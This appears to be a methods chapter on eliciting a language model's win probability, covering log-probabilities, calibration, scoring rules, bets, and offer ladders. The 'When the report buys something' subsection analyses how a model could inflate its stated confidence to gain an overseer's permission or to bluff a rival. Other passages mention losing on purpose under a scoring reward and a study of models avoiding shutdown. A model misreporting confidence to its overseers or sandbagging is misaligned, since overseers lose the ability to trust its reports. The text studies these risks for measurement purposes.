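A contest against an identical copy gives a baseline, because the gap should be zero. If the gap is 0.25, the researcher can subtract 0.25 from the gap in other contests, which would reduce the running example's gap from 0.40 to 0.15 and its win probability to 0.54. But the 0.25 may reflect real over-optimism as well as a bias toward the word, and the baseline can't separate the two. A researcher who wants to predict whether the model fights should remove only the bias toward the word, because over-optimism could affect that decision.

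### Temperature scaling

If token probabilities are consistently too extreme, a researcher can correct them using contests whose results are known. The standard correction, temperature scaling, divides every log-probability by the same number $T$ before normalising:

$$p_T = \frac{e^{\ell_W/T}}{e^{\ell_W/T} + e^{\ell_L/T}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell_W - \ell_L)/T}}.$$

A $T$ above 1 pulls the probabilities towards one half, and a $T$ below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. With $T = 2$, a win probability of 0.95 becomes 0.81, and the running example's 0.60 becomes 0.55.

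To choose $T$, the researcher sets aside some contests, tries different values on them, and keeps the one that gives the best calibration. The test uses other contests, because a value chosen on the test cases would look better than it is. Kumaran fitted a separate $T$ for each model and set of multiple-choice questions, using 500 or 1,000 questions that did not appear in the main experiment, and kept the value with the lowest expected calibration error. The model should be required to compete in every contest set aside, or the fitted $T$ might suit only those it gave itself a high probability of winning.

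With two options, $p_T$ depends only on the gap $\ell_W - \ell_L$, and it rises with the gap whatever the value of $T$. Scaling therefore leaves the ranking of contests by win probability unchanged, so it changes calibration but not AUROC.

With a third option, changing the temperature $T$ can change which of two contests has the higher win probability. Suppose one contest has probabilities of 0.60 for a win, 0.20 for a draw and 0.20 for a loss, and another has 0.55, 0.44 and 0.01. With $T = 2$, the win probabilities become 0.46 for the first contest and 0.49 for the second, which reverses their order.

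Temperature scaling also can't move a two-way probability across one half. If a model gives itself 0.60 in a hundred contests and wins forty, no value of $T$ will produce 0.40, and the best that a very large one can do is to bring every forecast close to 0.50. Over-optimism of the kind that the debaters showed needs a correction that can shift the numbers as well as stretch them. Platt scaling does this with two fitted numbers, $a$ and $b$:

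$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a x + b)}},$$

where $x$ is the raw score, such as the gap between the log-probabilities. Kumaran used it for the free-form answers, with fitted values of 1.44 for $a$ and −0.46 for $b$. As long as $a$ is positive, it leaves the ranking alone too.

### Reading the probabilities after the model has reasoned

When a model reasons before it answers, the text it has just written strongly affects the next token's probability. If the model concludes that it will probably win, "win" may get a probability of 0.99, even if the model estimated the chance at 60 percent in its reasoning. Researchers call this saturation. The token probability then mostly reflects the answer's agreement with the model's written conclusion.

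Kumaran dealt with this by cutting off the model's reasoning at 95 percent of its length, giving the truncated reasoning back to the model in a separate request, and asking for its current answer in a fixed format. This request was used only to read the probabilities, so it didn't change the original answer.

The cut-off point mattered a lot. On a set of hard expert questions, Gemini 3 Flash had often not settled on an option 95 percent of the way through its reasoning. Kumaran's measure of saturation was about 9 percent at that point and 71 percent once the reasoning was complete. The token probabilities at the earlier point barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.52, and the later ones reached only 0.58. Kumaran therefore used the later probabilities for these questions, even though they were saturated. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong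 ones better than token probabilities did in four of the seven combinations of reasoning model and question set where Kumaran could compare the two.

One could also make a reasoning model answer before it reasons. This seems promising because the forecasting model that Sarfati and colleagues tested mostly gave the same answer with or without reasoning. The answers might differ more in contests that call for long calculation, and many of the strongest models don't let users switch reasoning off.

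### Which models still return token probabilities

Access has become worse. By late 2026, outside researchers could not apply the method directly to several of the leading commercial models.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove any request for log-probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but the more capable GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. Even on models with the setting, the answer format can make log-probabilities unavailable. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer who tried to use log-probabilities as a confidence signal reported that those models returned an empty list when the request forced the answer into a fixed data structure. Asking for a plain one-word answer is therefore safer.

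Google announced log-probabilities for Gemini on its cloud platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*), but later withdrew them from newer models. Users in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* found that requests for log-probabilities from preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, which had previously worked, returned an error. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug and was told that it was intended and that 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. It is unclear whether Gemini 4 does. Outsiders may not be able to repeat the Gemini 3 Flash part of Kumaran's study, because Kumaran works at Google DeepMind and reached the model through an internal Google service.

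Anthropic offers a compatibility layer that lets programs written for OpenAI's service use Claude. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this layer ignores requests for log-probabilities without returning an error, so a researcher who moves an experiment from OpenAI's models to Claude could easily miss the problem.

Models with public weights are the main exception, because anyone with enough hardware can run them and read every probability. Kumaran did this with Google's Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. But public weights don't help much if the researcher uses somebody else's server. Kumaran had no log-probabilities for the options from Kimi K2 Think or GPT-oss-120B, although the weights of both are public. Spring, a Java framework, has a client library for DeepSeek's hosted chat service that includes log-probability settings, but it isn't clear that they work when the model reasons.

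### Counting answers instead

When a provider hides the probabilities, a researcher can estimate them by asking the same forced-choice question many times and counting. If the model answers "win" in 60 of 100 fresh contexts, its probability of answering "win" is about 0.60. The standard error of such an estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of answers. With 100 answers it is 0.05, so the true figure could easily be on the other side of the 0.65 threshold. Getting two standard errors down to 0.05, the distance between 0.60 and the threshold, takes nearly 400 answers. Anthropic's compatibility layer returns only one answer per request, so that means nearly 400 requests for a single contest.

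The count also depends on how the software picks tokens. Most services have a temperature setting, which divides the log-probabilities as temperature scaling does, but before the software picks a token. At a temperature of 1, the model answers "win" as often as its probabilities imply. At 0.5, a probability of 0.60 for "win" becomes a share of 0.69, which is enough to change the prediction from conceding to fighting. At 0, the software always picks the more probable word, so the share is 0 or 1.

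Researchers often can't choose the temperature for reasoning models. OpenAI tells users to remove the setting whenever reasoning is on. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* warns that the setting has no effect in that mode and doesn't trigger an error. Some services also cut off the least probable tokens before picking one. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* mentions a fixed cut-off that kept only the top 98 percent of the probability. Under such a rule, a model that gave "lose" a probability of 0.01 would never answer "lose", however often the researcher asked.

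Counting does have one advantage for reasoning models, which is that it gets around saturation. Each run may reason differently, and the share of "win" answers averages over all the lines of reasoning $r$ that the model might follow:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sum_r P(r) \cdot P(\text{win} \mid r).$$

The token probabilities at the end of one run give only $P(\text{win} \mid r)$, where $r$ is the reasoning sampled in that run. If 60 of 100 runs conclude that the model will win and 40 that it will lose, a single run might give a probability of 0.99 or 0.01, while the share of runs that predict a win is 0.60.

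The share of runs that answer "win" estimates the model's probability only if the runs disagree. If every run puts the chance of winning at 60 percent and therefore answers "win", the share is 100 percent. The threshold rule then predicts that the model will fight, even though its reasoning favours accepting the offer of 55. The researcher could instead ask each run for its percentage and average the answers, but that would be using stated odds again.

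## Wagers and proper scoring rules

A model that writes "73 percent" faces no penalty if the number is wrong. Economists who measure people's beliefs address this problem by paying for the accuracy of a stated probability, or by offering a bet and inferring the belief from the person's response. A researcher can make the same offers to a language model. In the running example, a third measurement would help because the stated odds of 0.73 and the token probability of 0.60 lie on opposite sides of the 0.65 threshold. Suppose the model's bets imply a probability of 0.62.

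### Why honesty minimises the Brier penalty

Suppose the researcher charges the model the squared gap between its report $r$ and the outcome, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A model that believes its chance is $p$ expects a penalty of

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and $(r-p)^2$ is zero only when $r = p$. A truthful report is therefore best whatever the belief, so the Brier rule is proper.

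Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. If the researcher uses the absolute difference between the report and the outcome instead of its square, the expected penalty is $p + r(1-2p)$, which is linear in $r$. For a belief of 0.62, it decreases as $r$ rises, so the best report is 1. The expected penalty is 0.38 for reporting 1 and 0.47 for reporting 0.62.

The logarithmic rule is also proper. It pays $\ln r$ after a win and $\ln(1-r)$ after a loss, so the expected score is

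$$p \ln r + (1-p)\ln(1-r).$$

The slope of the expected logarithmic score, $p/r - (1-p)/(1-r)$, is positive when the report $r$ is below the win probability $p$ and negative when it is above, so the score peaks at $r = p$. The logarithmic and Brier rules differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. Under the logarithmic rule, a model that loses after reporting 0.99 gets a score of −4.6, and one that loses after reporting 1 gets minus infinity. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

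The Brier and logarithmic rules both penalize small departures from an honest report only weakly. If a model's belief is 0.62, its expected Brier penalty is 0.236 for reporting 0.62 and 0.248 for reporting 0.73, an increase of 0.012. Under the logarithmic rule, the same exaggeration raises the expected penalty by 0.029. If the researcher charges 100 for each unit of Brier penalty, the exaggeration costs the model 1.21 on average. The charge would have to exceed 800 per unit for the exaggeration to cost as much as the 10 spent on fighting.

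Chance also makes the penalty for exaggerating hard to detect. The model that reports 0.73 gets a smaller penalty than an honest one whenever it wins, which happens 62 percent of the time if its belief is right. It takes more than 300 contests for the average difference in penalty to reach two standard errors. Yet this small exaggeration moves the report across the threshold and changes the prediction from conceding to fighting.

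### Reading a belief from the size of a bet

The researcher can give the model 100 to bet with instead of asking it for a number. The model can then buy tickets at the market price $q$, each of which pays 1 if the model wins the contest.

For a model that maximizes only its average winnings, the expected profit on each ticket is $p - q$. The model should spend everything on tickets if its belief $p$ is above the price $q$, and everything on the opposite bet if $p$ is below $q$. At a price of 0.50, beliefs of 0.62 and 0.95 both lead to a stake of 100, so the bet shows which side the model favours but not how strongly.

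Stake size becomes informative if the model dislikes risk in a known way. The usual assumption is logarithmic utility, under which doubling one's money is always worth the same. If such a bettor stakes a share $f$ of its money, a win multiplies its wealth by $1 - f + f/q$ and a loss multiplies it by $1 - f$. It therefore chooses $f$ to maximise

$$p \ln\left(1 - f + \frac{f}{q}\right) + (1-p)\ln(1-f).$$

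Setting the slope to zero gives

$$f = \frac{p-q}{1-q}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p = q + f(1-q).$$

Under the Kelly rule, a model that gives itself a probability $p$ of winning bets a fraction $(p-q)/(1-q)$ of its bankroll on a contract that costs $q$ and pays 1 if it wins, provided $p$ is above $q$. A stake of 24 out of 100 at a price of 0.50 therefore implies a belief of 0.50 + 0.24 × 0.50 = 0.62. If $p$ is below $q$, the model bets that it will lose and stakes a fraction $(q-p)/q$.

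The belief implied by a stake depends heavily on the assumed utility. Many careful gamblers stake only half of what the Kelly rule recommends, and for one of them a stake of 24 out of 100 implies a belief of 0.74. If a model acts as though it has another 100 elsewhere, the same stake is only 12 percent of its wealth and implies a belief of 0.56. Depending on the assumption, the same bet can therefore lead to a prediction that the model will fight or that it will concede.

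If the model stakes a fixed fraction $k$ of the Kelly amount, offering the bet at a second price helps separate its belief from $k$. A full Kelly bettor with a belief of 0.62 and a half-Kelly bettor with a belief of 0.74 stake the same amount at a price of 0.50, but at 0.60 the first stakes 5 and the second 17.5. Whatever $k$ is, the stake falls to zero when the price reaches the belief. The researcher should tell the model that the prices are random, because otherwise it may treat a price as other people's estimate of its chances and adjust its own.

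### Matching probabilities

The price at which the model stops betting is a better guide than the size of its bet. A researcher can look for that price directly by offering the model a choice between two ways of winning the same prize. Under option A, the model gets 100 if it wins the contest. Under option B, a random-number generator gives it a known chance $q$ of getting 100.

If $u$ is the value the model places on money, it prefers A when

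$$p\,u(100) + (1-p)\,u(0) > q\,u(100) + (1-q)\,u(0),$$

which simplifies to $p > q$ as long as it prefers 100 to nothing. Its attitude to risk has dropped out, because both options have the same two possible payments. The researcher raises $q$ until the model switches from A to B, and the switching point is its win probability.

Models don't always switch at a single value of $q$, so each choice should be repeated in many fresh contexts. Suppose the model picks A in 60 of 100 contexts when $q$ is 0.60 and in 35 of 100 when $q$ is 0.65. Linear interpolation then puts the even split at $q = 0.62$.

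The contest must take place whichever option the model picks. If choosing B lets the model skip the contest and its cost of 10, the model compares $100p - 10$ with $100q$ and switches at $q = 0.52$. The researcher would misread this early switch as pessimism.

The economist Edi Karni proposed two versions of this method in 2009. In the "declarative" version, participants name their switching point before a random draw fixes $q$. A participant who believes 0.62 but names 0.73 loses out only if the draw falls between the two numbers, which reduces their overall chance of the prize by $(r-p)^2/2$, or 0.006. The incentive is as flat as the Brier rule's. In the "clock" version, $q$ rises step by step and participants choose when to switch. Hao and Houser (2011) found that the clock version measures beliefs more accurately when enough participants are naive about the incentives. This is a reason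 to give a model a series of simple choices instead of asking it to name a switching point.

Matching probabilities are accurate only if people care only about the money. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* reports an experiment that measured how much people also value control, and found a sizable distortion. This matters especially for bets on one's own victory. If a model prefers to rely on its own ability, and values this as much as an extra 5 percentage points in its chance of the prize, it will switch to the lottery at 0.67 instead of 0.62, and the researcher will wrongly predict a fight.

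### Hedging against defeat

A contestant that already gains from winning can use a side bet to insure against losing. The contestant from the first section, for example, values money by its square root and ends the contest with 100 if it wins and 0 if it loses. The researcher offers it a further 100 by the matching method. Under option A, it ends with 200 or nothing. It prefers option B to an equal chance of payment under A, because B may pay out after a defeat, when the contestant needs the money most. If it believes its chance of winning is 0.62, it switches to B when B's chance of paying reaches 0.40. The method is independent of risk attitudes only when nothing else depends on the contest.

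Scoring rules have the same problem. Reporting a lower win probability reduces the penalty for losing, so a cautious contestant can limit that penalty by understating its chances.

Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues tested whether people hedge in *Belief Elicitation in Experiments* (2010). They found that hedging wasn't a major problem unless the opportunity was very prominent, in which case many participants took it. Researchers can remove the opportunity by choosing at random whether to pay for the contest or the bet. Participants are then never paid for both, so the bet can't insure them against losing the contest.

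With a language model, a simpler remedy is to ask about the bet in a separate conversation. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) asked for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations, partly to keep one from influencing the other. For a contest, the conversation about the bet can also leave out the prize for winning.

### What explaining the incentive does to people

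*The Binarized Scoring Rule* introduced another technique economists use to remove the effect of risk attitudes. The researcher pays a fixed prize if the report's squared error is smaller than a random number, and a smaller fixed prize otherwise, so accuracy affects only the chance of getting the larger prize. If the random number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.62 has a 76.4 percent chance of the larger prize when reporting 0.62 and a 75.2 percent chance when reporting 0.73.

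*Belief Elicitation* (2020), by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, reported that explaining the rule made participants less truthful, although in theory anyone who wants the larger prize should tell the truth. More than 40 percent of reports were false when participants had clear information about the incentives, and only 15 percent of participants were consistently truthful. Participants were most truthful when the researchers withheld the quantitative details.

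The published version, *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022), adds a test in which people weren't asked about their beliefs and instead chose directly among the payment schemes that different reports would produce. Most still didn't choose the one that is best in theory. They seem to have misjudged the incentives, which is easy to do when the best option is only slightly better than the options closest to it.

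The false reports leaned towards the centre of the scale, and a replication report that reanalysed the original data confirmed this. A person who believes a probability is 0.62 might therefore report 0.55. The debating models described earlier erred in the opposite direction, so a correction based on people may not suit models.

Simply asking may work about as well. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, compares the binarized rule and a version of the matching method with an unpaid question, all online. The theoretical advantages of the paid methods didn't always produce better data.

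### What a payment means to a model

People in these experiments keep the money they win, but a language model that "wins" 100 receives nothing, and the conversation usually ends soon afterwards. All the proofs above assume someone who prefers a larger payment to a smaller one. Yamin and colleagues point out that this assumption is hard to justify for a language model, and that credible incentives are difficult to give a model in a simulation.

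Describing a payment can still affect what a model writes. Developers train models to follow instructions, and "maximise your score" is an instruction. Models have also learned from text about gamblers and forecasters, and may imitate how such people write. In either case, the payment works as part of the prompt, so experiments are needed to test whether it makes the report more truthful.

Yamin and colleagues compared prompts with and without a scoring rule. They gave models short descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a diagnosis, such as structural heart disease or diabetes. One prompt asked only for the probability. The other added that the researchers would score the estimate by its squared difference from the true outcome, and asked for the model's best estimate. The study used four diagnostic tasks, with 200 cases in each and five repetitions.

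The table compares the average spread of repeated answers to the ordinary prompt with the average gap between answers to the two prompts. The average gap is a root mean square, which gives extra weight to large differences.

| Model | Spread under the ordinary prompt | Gap between prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.089 | 0.070 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.110 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.091 | 0.095 |
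| Llama 4 Scout | 0.097 | 0.218 |

Random variation alone would produce some gap. Two independent answers that each have a spread of 0.09 typically differ by about 0.13. The gaps for GPT-5 and DeepSeek are no larger than chance would produce, so there is no sign that the scoring rule affected their answers. Llama's gap is too large for chance to explain. On the diabetes task, its repeated answers had a spread of only 0.040, but the scoring rule moved them by 0.252.

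The gap measures how far Llama's answers moved but not whether they moved towards the truth. The stronger models' answers may have stayed steady because they already matched the report that the rule rewards, or because the models ignored the rule. Penalising the plain gap between report and outcome, rather than its square, would help to separate these explanations, because a model whose underlying estimate is 0.62 and that responds to incentives should then report 1. Yamin and colleagues wrote such a prompt, but their comparison covers only the squared penalty.

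The study used diagnoses, where the model has no opponent and no stake. Its results suggest that, in contests, adding a scoring rule to the prompt is unlikely to make a strong model's stated odds more honest and could change a weaker model's odds for unclear reasons.

### A betting game with imaginary coins

Stakes might be informative even if payments don't improve accuracy. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, tested this in a small preregistered pilot. Six models answered 100 questions in mathematics and logic. Three others (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking) read each question with a short description of the six models and predicted which would answer correctly.

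In nine runs, the predictors answered only yes or no. In the other nine, they also staked between 1 and 100,000 "LLMCoin" on each prediction at even odds, from a starting balance of 1,000,000. Each condition had 5,400 predictions. After each round of 25 questions, the predictors learned which predictions had been right.

Predictions with bets were right 81.5 percent of the time and those without bets 79.1 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.089). Accuracy improved by 12.0 percentage points from the first round to the last with bets, and by 2.9 points without them. Part of that gap arises because the betting runs started lower, at 75.3 percent compared with 79.4 percent. Apart from the money, the prompts also differed in how they described the predictor, as a careful forecaster in one and an expert gambler in the other.

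Larger stakes went with more accurate predictions:

| Stake in LLMCoin | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

Todasco reads this as a confidence signal that yes-or-no answers lack. It probably is one, but the table overstates how much the stakes reveal about confidence in individual predictions. The predictors began with 1 million coins and had an average of 4.3 million by the start of the last round. Since each round had 150 bets, the most they could stake per bet, on average, rose from about 6,700 to 29,000 coins. Their accuracy also rose, so large stakes would tend to go with correct predictions even if the predictors had bet the same amount on every question in a round. Dividing each stake by the coins available at the time would remove this effect.

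The large gap in accuracy between models also made the task easier. Four of the six models answered at least 90 percent of the questions correctly, while the other two answered 22 and 38 percent correctly. Always predicting success for the strong four and failure for the weak two would have been right 86 percent of the time, which is better than the predictors' average in either condition. Much of what the predictors learned may have been which models were weak.

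The stakes can't be read as probabilities either. Qwen began one run by staking a single coin on every question. Under the Kelly formula, that stake implies a believed probability of almost exactly 0.50, but 70 percent of Qwen's predictions in that round were right. Stakes smaller than the formula recommends were sensible, because it treats each bet separately and 150 bets had to share one bankroll, but Qwen could afford far more than one coin per bet. In three runs, the stakes also exceeded the budget by about 0.2 percent, so a researcher should enforce the budget with a program instead of relying on the model's arithmetic.

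The pilot didn't collect percentages from the predictors, so it can't show whether stakes are more informative than stated odds. It also didn't include any predictor betting on itself. The safest use of stakes is to rank a model's chances across many contests with the same bankroll. Converting one stake into a win probability needs more evidence about how that model bets, especially since Pal and colleagues found that models sometimes bet against their stated beliefs.

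### Training on the score

Developers can make a score affect the model by using it as the reward in training. The model still receives no money, but training adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This doesn't require the model to want anything or understand the scoring rule.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer questions and state its confidence. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being correct and the model reports $r$, the expected reward is

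$$p - \left[(r-p)^2 + p(1-p)\right] = p^2 - (r-p)^2.$$

The best report is again $p$, which gives an expected score of $p^2$. This score is higher for answers that are more likely to be correct, so the model also has an incentive to give its best answer.

The logarithmic rule doesn't guarantee this. A model that honestly reported a 0.62 chance of being correct would expect a reward of −0.04, while one that deliberately answered wrong and reported 0 would get 0. The equivalent in a contest is to forecast defeat and then lose on purpose. The Brier rule has the same flaw if the model is rewarded only for the accuracy of its forecast, because a model that plans to lose can predict the result perfectly. The score therefore has to be combined with a reward for winning that is large enough to outweigh the benefit of losing on purpose.

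The training worked well on questions like those the model had practised. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the expected calibration error was 0.37 after ordinary training for correctness and 0.03 after training with the Brier penalty. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0 and 62.1 percent. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the calibration error fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still far too large for a contest in which win probabilities of 0.62 and 0.73 lead to different decisions.

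Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, applied the Brier rule to the probabilities of the number tokens themselves. If the model gives probability $P(v)$ to writing $v$ percent, the penalty is

$$\sum_{v=0}^{100} P(v)\left(y - \frac{v}{100}\right)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the average Brier penalty over all the numbers the model might write. It is smallest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being correct.

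With only 2,000 training examples, the method reduced the average calibration error of Llama 3.1 8B over five sets of questions from 0.28 to 0.11 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.67. The calibration error of Qwen2.5-7B fell less, from 0.38 to 0.29. A perfectly trained model would always write the same number for a given contest, so the spread of its answers would no longer indicate uncertainty.

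Training of this kind changes the model the researcher set out to measure. Neither study tested whether the model's decisions under stakes changed along with its reports, so the retrained model's odds may be a worse guide to whether the original model would fight.

### When the report buys something

The discussion so far has assumed that a model's report affects only its score, but reports often have other effects. A model that states a high chance of winning may scare its rival into conceding, or persuade a human overseer to let it fight. The model then has a second incentive that competes with the scoring rule, and the truthful report is no longer the best one.

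Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analysed the case of permission. Suppose the overseer lets the model act only if it reports at least $r_0$. Permission is worth $B$ to the model, and the overseer charges $w$ times the Brier penalty. For a model whose belief $p$ is below $r_0$, raising the report just enough to get permission adds $w(r_0-p)^2$ to the expected penalty. It pays to exaggerate whenever

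$$B > w(r_0-p)^2.$$

Suppose the overseer in the running example requires a report of 0.65 and multiplies the penalty by 100, and that permission is worth 4 to the model, perhaps because its training rewarded it for acting without help. If the model's belief is 0.62, exaggerating adds only 0.09 to its expected penalty. Even if its belief matched its true chance of 0.50, reporting 0.65 would add 2.25, still less than the value of permission. Every model with a belief between 0.45 and 0.65 would report exactly 0.65, so the overseer could not tell their beliefs apart.

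The overseer can allow for this by requiring a higher report. If the requirement is 0.85, only models with a belief of at least 0.65 find it worthwhile to report that much. The decisions are then correct, although many of the reports are still false. This stops working when permission is worth more than 12.25, because some models with beliefs below 0.65 would then report even a probability of 1. A gradual rule also leads to false reports. If the overseer approves with a probability equal to the report, a model that believes 0.62 does best by reporting 0.64.

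Deterrence can make exaggeration cheaper still. If the rival concedes, there is no contest to score, so a bluff that works costs nothing.

Lovén and colleagues also showed how this pressure distorts reports without any intention to deceive. They had Qwen2.5-7B produce up to 32 answers to each of 100 tasks, recorded a confidence for each answer, and selected the answer with the best combination of Brier score and a bonus for confidence above a cut-off. On tasks where the model's accuracy was below a cut-off of 0.7, 65.8 percent of the selected answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 18.6 percent when there was only one answer. Selecting from 32 answers without a bonus halved the Brier score. With the largest bonus, the score was 41 percent worse than without one.

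The model had no information about the bonus, and its "confidence" was only the average likelihood of its text. The experiment therefore shows how selection affects reports, but it does not test whether a model would exaggerate if told what it could gain from a high number. Training that rewards the same combination could have a similar effect to selection.

Small exaggerations are hard to detect. By the paper's bound, about 600 scored reports are enough to detect an inflation of 0.10 with a 5 percent risk of error in each direction. About 6,700 are enough to detect an inflation from 0.62 to 0.65 with the same risk.

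One remedy that Lovén and colleagues propose is to have one model act and a second model, with the same information, supply the report and be rewarded only for its accuracy. A researcher measuring a win probability can do something similar by asking in a private conversation, where no rival sees the answer and no permission depends on it. Asking privately doesn't remove overconfidence, as the debaters' private estimates show.

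## Inferring the belief from choices at different stakes

A researcher can also leave out the bets and the question about winning, and use the decision to fight or concede itself. The method is to change the amount on offer and find where the model's choice flips. For a model that cares only about its average payoff, the decision threshold at the switching offer $s^*$ equals its belief:

$$p = \frac{s^* + c}{V}.$$

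If the model in the running example switches at an offer of 52.5, its choice-implied belief is (52.5 + 10)/100 = 0.625.

### The offer ladder

The researcher keeps the description of the contest fixed and changes only the offer. Every choice takes place in a fresh context. Suppose the researcher asks 50 times at each of six offers and gets these results:

| Offer | Times the model fights, out of 50 |
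|---|---|
| 40 | 46 |
| 45 | 41 |
| 50 | 31 |
| 55 | 19 |
| 60 | 9 |
| 65 | 4 |

The next step is to fit a logistic curve, which gives the probability of fighting at each offer $s$:

$$P(\text{fight} \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 s)}}.$$

Here $\beta_0$ is about 10.5 and $\beta_1$ is about −0.2. The curve passes through one half where $\beta_0 + \beta_1 s = 0$, so the switching point is $-\beta_0/\beta_1$, or 52.5. Its standard error with these 300 choices is about 0.7, so the implied belief is between 0.61 and 0.64 with reasonable confidence. At the original offer of 55, the model mostly concedes, as a belief of 0.625 predicts, but the slope is gradual enough that it still fights 38 percent of the time.

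Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, used this design to test whether models give up points in a game to avoid consequences such as shutdown or a loss of computing power. They described each consequence at 11 levels of intensity, made 50 separate calls at each level, and calculated the switching point with the same formula. Only 15 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence had a switching point within the range tested.

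If the model never switches between fighting and accepting across the ladder of offers, its choices give only a bound on its belief. For example, if it still fights every time at 65, its implied belief is above 0.75. An offer of 95 is worth including because no belief justifies refusing it. A model that refuses it has misread the task or is responding to something other than the payoffs.

A perfectly clean switch leaves the slope with no finite estimate. If the model always fights at 50 and always concedes at 55, for example, a steeper curve always fits better. The researcher then knows only that the implied belief is between 0.60 and 0.65, and needs to test more offers between 50 and 55. Clean switches are likely with models that reason before answering. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-4B choices between a sure amount and a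 gamble with known odds. With reasoning turned on, the model switched sharply from one to the other near the point where their average payoffs were equal.

The order of the options can move the switching point. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments with stated returns and risks. When the two investments were identical, several models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, picked the same label almost every time. This bias matters most near the switching point, where the options are close in value. Suppose listing an option first adds 0.5 to its log-odds and the slope is −0.2. The model then switches at 55 when "fight" comes first and at 50 when "concede" does, implying beliefs of 0.65 and 0.60. As with token probabilities, averaging over both orders removes this bias. Buchanan and Foster also found that adding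 a clearly worse third investment changed the odds between the first two, so a ladder should offer the same two options throughout.

The researcher should tell the model that a random draw sets the offer, as with the price of a bet. Otherwise the model may take a generous offer as a sign that its rival is weak, which flattens the curve and can move the switching point.

Forcing a choice also hides cases where the model has no preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between values such as truthfulness and privacy, both in the abstract and in concrete dilemmas. When they allowed "equal preference" and "depends" as answers, some models gave one of these almost every time. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation between the abstract and concrete choices rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when only the abstract questions allowed neutral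 answers. For many models, it fell to around zero or below when both kinds of question allowed them. Moral dilemmas have no numerical stakes, but a researcher could do something similar by running a second ladder that allows "no preference". The switch in the forced version is probably real if those answers cluster around 52.5, but it may reflect little more than the order of the options if they are common at every offer.

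The evidence from people is one reason to use a series of simple choices instead of asking the model which offer would make it indifferent, even though asking might be quicker. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) gives another, from a similar test with purchases. It asked models for the most a user would pay for an item, and for the price change that would make the user indifferent between two offers. The price change should follow from the maximum prices by subtraction, but the models' judgments were not consistent.

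### One switching point, several beliefs

The figure of 0.625 depends on the assumption that the model chooses only by average payoff. The model could also switch at 52.5 if its belief were lower and it preferred fighting, or if its belief were higher and it was cautious or had learned in training to prefer settling.

Suppose the model values fighting for its own sake at 12.5. A belief of 0.50 then gives 50 − 10 + 12.5 = 52.5. If training has instead made settling worth an extra 10.5 to the model, a belief of 0.73 gives 73 − 10 − 10.5 = 52.5. The contestant from the first section starts with 10 and values money by its square root. Taking an offer of 52.5 leaves it with 62.5, so it switches at that offer if its belief is $\sqrt{62.5}/\sqrt{100}$, or 0.79. The ladder alone therefore cannot show whether the model believes its stated odds of 0.73 or has correctly put its chance at 0.50.

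Changing the prize helps with some of these explanations. The table shows where each model would switch if the prize doubled to 200.

| Belief | Preference | Switch at a prize of 100 | Switch at a prize of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Fighting is worth an extra 12.5 | 52.5 | 102.5 |
| 0.625 | Only the average payoff matters | 52.5 | 115 |
| 0.73 | Settling is worth an extra 10.5 | 52.5 | 125.5 |
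| 0.79 | Money counts by its square root | 52.5 | 115 |

A fixed taste for fighting or settling adds the same amount to both switching points, so it drops out of the difference between them. In the first row, the switching point rises by 50 when the prize rises by 100, which gives the correct belief of 0.50. With more than two prizes, the researcher can fit one curve to all the choices:

$$P(\text{fight} \mid V, s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_V V + \beta_s s)}}, \qquad p = -\frac{\beta_V}{\beta_s}.$$

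*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) uses a ratio of this kind to work out what a model would pay for different features, from its choices in 240 dilemmas.

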